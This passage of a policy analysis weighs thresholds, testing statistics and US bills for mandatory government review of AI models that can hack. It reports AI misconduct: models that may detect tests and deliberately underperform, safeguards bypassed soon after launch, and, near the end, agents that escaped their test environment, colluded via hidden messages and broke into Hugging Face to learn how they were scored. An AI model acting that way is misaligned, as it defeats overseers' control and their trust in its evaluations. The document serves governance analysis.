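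| Sale to infrastructure operators | Usually | Buyer and seller | Office software | Models that attackers buy | Use a reseller |
| Size of an update | Yes | Developer | Large changes that add no danger | Small changes with large effects | Split the update |
| Incidents | No | Victims, investigators, developer | Widely used models with a minor role | Attacks that nobody traces | Don't monitor the service |

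Suppose that in a hypothetical year developers release 200 models, and five of them can write working attacks on widely used software. Forty of the models exceed a compute threshold, including four of those five. One in ten models above the threshold is dangerous, compared with one in 160 below it, so an agency with few examiners should start with the models above the threshold.

If the agency treated every model above the line as dangerous, it would hold back 36 harmless models, including some that defenders could use. Only testing can distinguish the four dangerous models from those 36. Lowering the line might catch the fifth dangerous model, but it would also catch many more harmless ones. To find the fifth without lowering the line, officials would need random checks or the power to call in a model from below it, as antitrust agencies can with mergers that didn't have to be reported.

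## Can a capability test serve as the trigger?

Someone has to decide what a model must do in a capability test to count as dangerous before the test can identify dangerous models. If a law covers any model that "threatens critical infrastructure" without saying more, the examiners have to make that decision. One examiner might send Heron for review because it can explain how a pump controller works, while another might clear it because it has never stopped a real pump.

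### From a legal phrase to a score

The drafters have to start with the harm, such as an attack that cuts off water, power or hospital care for 100,000 people for more than a day. They could then directly limit how much a model may raise the chance of such an attack. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to measure reliably, and advises companies to use them mainly to choose sensible capability thresholds. Measuring the risk is still a problem, because nobody can say with confidence how much Heron changes the odds that a town loses its water next year.

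The drafters must therefore identify the steps an attacker needs to cause the harm, and choose tasks that represent them. Two tasks fit the evidence so far: writing a working attack on widely used software, and taking over a simulated company network starting from an ordinary employee's account. Neither task involves operating industrial equipment such as pumps, so a model that succeeds at both may still be unable to cut off a water supply. The tasks are a better guide to the danger for banks and hospitals, where an attacker can stop the service from the office network.

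The law would also have to set the score that counts and the conditions of the test, and the conditions can matter more than the score. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the looser settings for approved defenders, four attempts succeeded. With the settings for approved attack testers, nothing was blocked and 34 succeeded. If a law required review at a 50% success rate, Opus 5.5 would fall far below or well above that threshold depending on the safeguard settings, which the law might not specify.

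A trigger should use the model's test result without safeguards. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A developer with strong safeguards can still present them during the review as a reason to allow the release.

### The thresholds already in use

Companies have written such thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the most detailed on hacking, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

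| Threshold | What the model can do | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | OpenAI |
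| Google DeepMind, first version (2024) | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure | Google DeepMind |
| US "covered frontier model" | Classified | The NSA's director |

The 2024 wording of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one of twelve company policies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, came closest to the legal phrase, because it mentioned infrastructure and specified the attacker. Testing a model directly against that wording would be slow, because examiners would have to recruit amateurs, give the model to half of them and compare the two groups. By contrast, a test in which the model attacks a simulated network by itself can run overnight.

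The thresholds in the change log of Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concern weapons, such as biological ones, and the automation of AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law.

A legislature could not copy OpenAI's wording unchanged, because it puts no numbers on "many" or "hardened". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, after further tests, it had concluded that Astra was. Yet in Irregular's tests, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Both findings can be right, since a model might break into many well-protected systems and fail against many others. A company can use its own judgement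 in such a case, but a developer facing a legal duty needs to know how many systems meet the threshold.

The definition of severe harm is also only loosely linked to the ability being tested. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The financial figure is more than a hundred times lower, but the description of the most dangerous hacking ability is almost word for word the same, so OpenAI evidently did not derive that description from either figure.

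Outsiders can make these criticisms of OpenAI because they can read its thresholds, but they can't read the NSA's. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review and called the process "productive". The public knows that Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, but not whether the government classifies it as a covered frontier model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that even a developer's own staff may not learn the government's threshold if they lack security clearance.

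Secrecy is a bigger problem because the same official sets the standard and decides who has met it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

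### How many attempts are enough?

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at a simulated network. If Heron succeeds in three of them, the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the law set a threshold of 50%, regulators could not tell with confidence whether Heron was above or below it.

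Drafters could require review for any model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts, but this rule would often miss a model that rarely succeeds. At a true success rate of 30%, a model fails all ten attempts with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the rule catches it about 97% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, that probability is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the rule catches the model only about 40% of the time.

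A low success rate, like the 5% model's, is more worrying in a test of finding software flaws than in a test of moving through a network. An attacker looking for flaws can work on his own copy of the software, where nobody sees his failures. At 5% per attempt, he has a 95% chance of at least one success in 59 attempts. Inside a hospital's network, the first few failures might set off an alarm and end the attack.

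Examiners can also make 59 attempts. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Examiners would also have to require more successes, because a model with a true success rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts.

More attempts at the same task improve the estimate only for that task. If the simulated network has a fault that happens to suit Heron, Heron will benefit from it in all 59 attempts. Examiners learn more by spreading the attempts over a dozen different targets.

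### How many harmless models would a test delay?

In the invented year, 40 models exceeded the compute threshold, and four of them were dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of harmless ones would flag, on average, 3.6 of the four dangerous models and 7.2 of the 36 harmless ones. Officials would review about 11 models, of which only a third were dangerous. Even a fairly accurate test produces this many false alarms when harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

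The test still avoids a lot of delay. If each review takes 30 days, reviewing every model would delay harmless ones by a total of 1,080 days, compared with 216 days if officials review only the flagged models. Staff time would fall from 6,000 person-days to 1,620, using the earlier made-up figure of 150 person-days per full examination. However, the test would miss an average of two dangerous models every five years.

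Officials can change this balance by moving the cut-off score. The accuracy figures below are also invented, but any real test would have the same kind of trade-off.

| Cut-off score | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models cleared | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Total delay to harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 95% | 4.6 | 1.2 | 54 days |
| Middle | 90% | 80% | 10.8 | 0.4 | 216 days |
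| Low | 98% | 55% | 20.1 | 0.08 | 486 days |
| No test; review every model | 100% | None | 40 | None | 1,080 days |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle takes about eight extra reviews for each additional dangerous model caught. Lowering it from middle to low takes about 29, and going from there to reviewing every model takes about 250. Eight reviews seem well worth doing to stop a model that could help someone shut down a hospital. Twenty-nine might be too many for a paid service that the developer can withdraw, but reasonable for open weights that nobody can recall. These figures support a lower cut-off for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

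The table is based on the optimistic assumption that a full review always recognises a dangerous model. It also depends on dangerous models staying rare. If 20 of the 40 were dangerous, the same test would flag 22, more than half, and the targeted review would be turning into a review of every frontier model. That could happen within a few years as hacking ability spreads.

### When the test is wrong

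**Weak testing.** A model may fail a test only because the test was run poorly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

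OpenAI also sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold if tests can't rule it out. This is a sensible precaution for a company applying its own safeguards, but if a law required proof that a model was below the threshold, weak tests could put almost every new model into review. Anthropic found in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective.

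Testing a model without safeguards can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards to allow complete testing of their hacking abilities. A law that requires tests without safeguards must therefore also require a secure place to run them.

**Models that recognise a test.** A model might do worse on purpose if it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two limits of its assessment: the company's models may notice tests more often than it believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities. Repeating the test doesn't help, since a model that holds back once may hold back 59 times. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a test that overcomes this behaviour or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true abilities. Examiners could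 also fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rises far more than the extra training can explain.

Tests can also overstate ability, for example when the simulated network has no defenders. For a trigger, overstating ability is less serious than understating it, because reviewers can correct a false alarm but never examine a model that the test has cleared.

**Fixed cut-offs can become outdated.** GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A 50% cut-off would have cleared the first model and flagged the second. OpenAI expected its next models to continue the trend. If they do, a fixed cut-off will soon flag every new model the company makes. Officials would then need harder tasks, and would have to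 decide whether an ability that once caused alarm still warrants a review.

OpenAI was slow to revise its own thresholds. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, it classed Astra as Critical. The White House order requires officials to "maintain" the classified benchmark but gives no date for revising the threshold, and a fixed date would make it clear when a revision was late.

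**Total ability or added ability.** Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. If attackers can already download a model as good as Heron, a review of Heron delays its customers and protects hardly anyone. This is the best argument for measuring what a model adds to existing tools rather than its total ability.

A rule based only on added ability can miss a large increase that comes in small steps. Suppose the government reviews a model only if its success rate is more than ten percentage points above that of the best available model. Five successive releases that each add eight points would all avoid review, though together they add forty.

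OpenAI's framework partly avoids this by comparing harms with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI, a baseline that doesn't rise with each new model. The framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. A law could likewise use total ability to decide which models enter review, then let examiners clear a model quickly if attackers already have an equally capable one.

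### A two-stage trigger

The text below illustrates how a law might implement De Mooy's idea of a public screen and secret tests. It doesn't come from an actual bill, and its numbers would need testing before anyone relied on them.

1. *Screen.* Before giving a general-purpose model to anyone outside the company, a developer must submit it for testing if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if the developer has good reason to think it can write working attacks on widely used software. The count includes the training of any other model whose answers the developer used as training data.
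2. *Call-in.* The agency may test any other general-purpose model, chosen at random or for reasons that it states in writing.
3. *Test.* An approved tester makes 60 attempts on at least 12 targets that the developer has not seen. In half of the attempts, the model must find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. In the other half, it must take over a simulated, defended company network from an ordinary employee's account. The tester works in a secure facility, turns off the model's safeguards, uses the best tools available and reports any new flaw to the software's maker. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the tester first fine-tunes the model for hacking.
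4. *Threshold.* A model enters review if it succeeds in at least 12 attempts, or in at least three if the developer plans to publish its weights.
5. *Revision.* Every six months, the agency must publish new task categories and scores or its reasons for keeping the old ones. If more than half of the models tested in that time entered review, it must explain why the threshold is not too low. A change applies only to models submitted at least 30 days after the agency publishes it.
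6. *Dispute.* Within five working days of the result, the developer may ask an independent assessor to repeat the test. The assessor may see the record of every attempt and must report within ten working days. If the agency rejects the assessor's finding, it must give the developer written reasons.

Developers could read all six clauses, but the targets would stay secret. Using sixty attempts instead of ten also makes the result depend much less on luck. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a model with a true success rate of 30% would enter review 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would enter less than 2% of the time. With the lower cut-off for open weights, the 10% model would enter review about 95% of the time.

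The three models below are invented. Heron and Egret belong to Calder, and Osprey is a large model that another company trained mainly for translation.

| Model | Operations counted | Successes in 60 attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 2 × 10^26 | 21 | Enters review, whether sold as a service or published |
| Egret | Just over 2 × 10^26, including Heron's | 7 | No review as a paid service; enters review if Calder plans to publish the weights |
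| Osprey | 3 × 10^26 | 1 | No review |

Osprey's developer would have to submit the model even though it is harmless, but probably wouldn't wait long. A tester can run many attempts at once, and even the slower of the two Astra models typically finished Zero Energy in less than two days. Finding unknown flaws in real software could take longer. A dispute, mostly a risk for models near the threshold, would add at most three weeks, so Calder should submit Heron soon after training ends in January if it wants to keep its 1 March date with partners.

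Egret is a harder case. It qualifies for the test only because the law also counts Heron's training. If Calder sells Egret first and later decides to publish it, the lower cut-off applies, and the tester has to fine-tune the model and test it again.

A rival could build a model as capable as Egret from scratch with the 6 × 10^24 operations that Egret's training took. If the rival never tested the model's hacking ability, it would have no particular reason to suspect a problem and no duty to submit the model. The agency could still catch the model through a random check, but most small models would never be checked.

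## What would a mandatory review law contain?

Once a trigger brings Heron into review, a reviewer has to examine it by a set date and needs some power over its release. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would give that job to the NSA. The bill is in effect a compulsory version of the White House's voluntary review.

### The American AI Security Act

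Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would also receive information about the model's training, the developer's safety tests and the deployment plans. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the White House's review concerns only hacking.

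The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, which makes the recommendations closer to orders. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could deploy the model.

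Rep. Josh Gottheimer argued for a mandatory system in June, in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He accepted that well-meaning companies had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but he didn't trust every company to do the same. A voluntary system can't force a developer to join, and in June the administration was still pressing Meta to do so.

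Suppose the bill is law, Commerce's regulations cover Heron, and giving a model to trusted partners counts as a release. Calder submits Heron on 30 January, hoping to give it to the partners on 1 March as planned. The findings below are invented.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 0 | Calder gives the NSA access to Heron, its own test results and its plan to publish the weights on 1 June |
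| 9 February | 10 | Examiners confirm that Heron can write working attacks on the utilities' remote-access software |
| 1 March | 30 | The NSA extends the review, so the partners don't get Heron |
| 21 March | 50 | The NSA recommends a stronger classifier for the paid service and no release of the weights |
| 31 March | 60 | The extension ends while Calder is still training the classifier |
| 11 April | 71 | Calder finishes the classifier and opens the service, ten days late |
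| 1 June | 122 | Calder can't publish the weights, because the recommendation still stands |

The NSA may examine Heron for at most sixty days, but that limit doesn't cover the time Calder needs to make the changes. A recommendation against publishing the weights could last indefinitely unless the law gives it an end date or lets Calder appeal. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 mentions an appeal.

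The maker of the remote-access software faces the worst delay, getting Heron 41 days late. The NSA could reduce the harm by reporting the flaws to the company on 9 February. A better law would also let the agency approve access for defenders while the rest of the review continues.

"Substantially modified" needs a careful definition too. If Calder retrained Heron itself to refuse attack requests, the safer version might need another 30-day review, which would push the launch to 11 May. A developer shouldn't have to wait longer because it did what the reviewers asked, so a short retest would make more sense.

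If the NSA had made no recommendations by 31 March, Calder could have released Heron the next day with its original safeguards.

### The rival proposals

In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. This account comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based mostly on unnamed sources.

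A duty of care covers choices that a pre-release examiner might never see, such as how carefully Calder guards Heron's weights. But it gives Calder little guidance in advance, because nobody knows exactly what the duty requires until regulators or courts have applied it to real cases.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. On 7 October she published her own six-point framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and models with dangerous capabilities would get closer review. Cantwell left enforcement for later negotiations, so it is not clear whether a model that failed the tests would have to stay off the market.

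Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Its sponsors split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

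The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations. They would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring, much as Illinois's auditors will, rather than approve each model. The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Heron would reach its partners on 1 March unless the secretary intervened. He might hesitate, because a model's ability to write attacks does not prove that an attack is imminent.

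On 30 November, Dario Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.

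He also proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build better ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself. Such a wait would slow work on Calder's next model, but it need not delay Heron's release to the people repairing the utilities' software.

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics thought it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control.

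| Proposal | Review before release | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of 30 days, with 30 more possible | Deployment generally depends on the NSA's recommendations | Referred to two House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Testing, with the tester in dispute | Government may block; developer may go to court | No text published when the talks became known in September |
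| Cantwell framework | Continuous testing against NIST standards | Undecided | Principles only |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside assessment of the company | Emergency order against imminent catastrophic risk | With a House committee; Trahan reworking it |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessment and compulsory tests | Government may block training or deployment | An outline, not a bill |

### Prospects in the next Congress

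Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This happened to a similar bill from December 2024, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and banned the deployment of risky models. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so a united Democratic party would still need at least four Republicans. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House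 and 11 in the Senate.

Another obstacle is disagreement over whether federal law should override state law. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause made it harmful overall. Its supporters answer that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies without protecting anyone much better. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not signed on. The change may please Democrats, but it could lose the bill some of the Republican votes it needs.

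Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which core ideas a final law could include. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's audience in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Those measures look more likely to pass than a law that lets the NSA hold back a model.

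### Who should do the reviewing?

The NSA has staff with security clearances and long experience of breaking into computers. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace a government review, and he is probably right about the hacking tests. But under his bill the NSA would also judge biological and chemical dangers, which differ from its usual work. Cantwell would involve the national laboratories and experts in biodefence and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

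The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments, and a model like Heron may find flaws that the agency would rather leave unfixed but a water company would want fixed at once. The agency's budget and staff numbers are classified, so the public could not tell whether it missed a deadline because the case was hard or because it had too few staff.

CAISI is a civilian body in the Commerce Department and can more easily explain its work in public, but it needs more money and firmer legal standing. The Great American AI Act draft would have written the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That annual amount is about a fifth of what the two merger agencies spent on antitrust work in 2025. Congress would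 still have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would also create the centre by statute. Another House Science Committee (2026) text would merely allow the Commerce Secretary to study what further powers and funding the centre needs. A software trade group complained in February that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lacked resources (Office of Sen. Young, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026).

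A deadline makes staffing harder because the agency needs enough examiners for its busiest month. In the earlier made-up example, a full examination takes 150 person-days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so finishing on time would take seven or eight people. If four developers submitted models in the same week, the agency would need about thirty examiners. If each cost a hypothetical $500,000 per year, the total would be $15 million a year, which CAISI could afford if Congress provided the $100 million. Finding thirty people who know how to attack computer networks, can get a security clearance and will work for less than an AI company would pay may be harder than funding their positions.

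CISA would probably not run the tests, but someone would have to warn utilities about what reviewers find. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in the 2027 budget, $77 million more than in 2026, MeriTalk reports. The proposal includes more than $60 million to hire staff for critical positions, and a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for each state or territory. That adviser might be the only federal official who could help a small water company understand a warning.

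Private evaluators could add staff faster than an agency can. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of professional conduct. SB 813's protection would give Calder a good reason to seek certification, but victims of an attack might lose part of their claim if the certifier was careless. Amodei would keep companies liable even when they comply with the safety rules, according to InfoCom.

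The other difficulty is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine developers regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. An evaluator that fails a model may not get more work from developers. The agency could remove most of that pressure by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from a fund to which every developer contributes.

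Private evaluators also need standards to measure against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on this ground, saying it reads as a list of duties even though evaluations and audits depend on earlier steps. ARI wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's framework, because outsiders have nothing to check when companies judge their own standards.

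The law could divide the review work by type of danger. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while a third party might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. For Heron, the NSA could run the hacking tests, private evaluators could repeat disputed ones, and a Commerce official could make the decision and publish the reasons. This would make someone outside the NSA accountable for the result, but it would not be enough to keep politics out, because the Commerce Secretary also answers to the president.

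### Is holding back a model a restraint on speech?

A government order that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust far more than punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model counts as speech, courts could view an order to hold Heron back with the same distrust.

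Courts considered an early version of this question in cases about encryption. Under export rules, Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. That ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. But in 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

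Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads Heron's trillion parameters that way, so the government could argue that it is regulating what the model does. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted this kind of argument about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted the program's function. A review that tests only whether Heron can break into computers is easier to defend on this basis than one that also judges its political answers.

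The free speech argument against mandatory review is stronger for published weights, which researchers study and build on, than for access to a paid service. This is awkward for supporters of review, because their safety case for holding back a release is also strongest for weights. The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech.

A careful legislature would therefore write a law that courts could uphold under either answer. When the Supreme Court considered film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965, it required a short, fixed review period and a quick court decision, and it made the censor go to court and prove the case. In 2002 it exempted permit systems that don't depend on the content of speech from the strictest of these requirements, but they still need clear standards and access to a judge. The American AI Security Act has the fixed period. The draft by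 Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar gives developers access to a court, but they would have to sue. Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman*, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a release.

Congress also has to grant the review power explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. The export order against Anthropic rested on a law that wasn't written for AI models. A new statute that named the reviewer, the models, the danger and the remedy would provide that authorisation, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

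### Keeping a review from becoming a licence

For the models it covers, the American AI Security Act would work like a licensing requirement for up to sixty days. Calder could not release Heron until the NSA finished its review or the time ran out, and any recommendations might delay the release further. Limiting how many models the law covers is therefore the most important safeguard. If Commerce's regulations covered every new frontier model, a strict deadline would shorten the delay, but the law would still work like licensing for all of them.

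Broad definitions can cause this unintentionally. Senator Mark Warner's draft text (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It also includes any model that somebody could modify to reach that level. Since people can retrain published weights for hacking, the definition might cover many fairly weak open models. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an "advanced" system without meeting the law's requirements, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. With penalties that large, a developer unsure whether the law covers its model will probably submit it to be safe.

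Written reasons take little effort to produce and make abuse harder. An official who wants to delay Heron for political reasons would have to give a technical reason, which other experts could test. Calder also needs an appeal that ends while Heron is still worth selling. The median leading model stays ahead for 49 days, so a six-month court case would be of little use. The law could require a ruling within ten working days, by a judge or panel cleared to see the classified tests.

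An expiry date, perhaps after three years, would make Congress reconsider the law and judge whether the review had found anything that developers had missed. But the law could also lapse during a budget dispute. Congress let a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapse at the end of September 2025 and did not revive it until November, although hardly anybody had argued for ending it.

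Deemed clearance is the hardest of these safeguards to judge. Critics say it rewards understaffing the agency. A president who disliked the law could leave the examiners' posts empty, and every model would be cleared at the deadline and appear to have official approval. Developers would have a reason to lobby against the agency's budget, or to overwhelm the examiners by submitting their models in the same week.

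If the law no longer allowed release by default when the office failed to act, an office with no staff would hold back every covered model, including those that defenders need. A president could also block a company he disliked by doing nothing.

Congress could make neglect harder under either rule. Filing fees would let the agency's income grow with its workload, as they do in merger control. The law could start the review clock only when the developer's submission was complete, and require the agency to report each missed deadline to Congress within a week. If a missed deadline allowed a model's release, the law could call this a release by default rather than a clearance, so that people wouldn't mistake it for approval and the government could still act on later evidence.

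That freedom is of little use once people have downloaded Heron's weights. For releases of weights, the law could let the agency ask a judge for a one-month extension before the deadline passes, and the weights would stay unreleased until the judge rules. Even an agency with too few examiners might be able to send a lawyer to court.

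## What does a review before release miss?

Under the American AI Security Act, Calder would hand Heron to the NSA on 30 January, soon after finishing its training. By then Calder's engineers would have been running unfinished versions for months, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage of development. A review of Heron also wouldn't address models that foreign developers publish or what customers later build around Heron.

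### Use before release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models on its own computers, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model meant only for internal use.

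METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, separate runs of these models that were supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible test tasks, and the investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted.

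A review at release would have come too late, and the main model would probably never have had one. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. But the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was, and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

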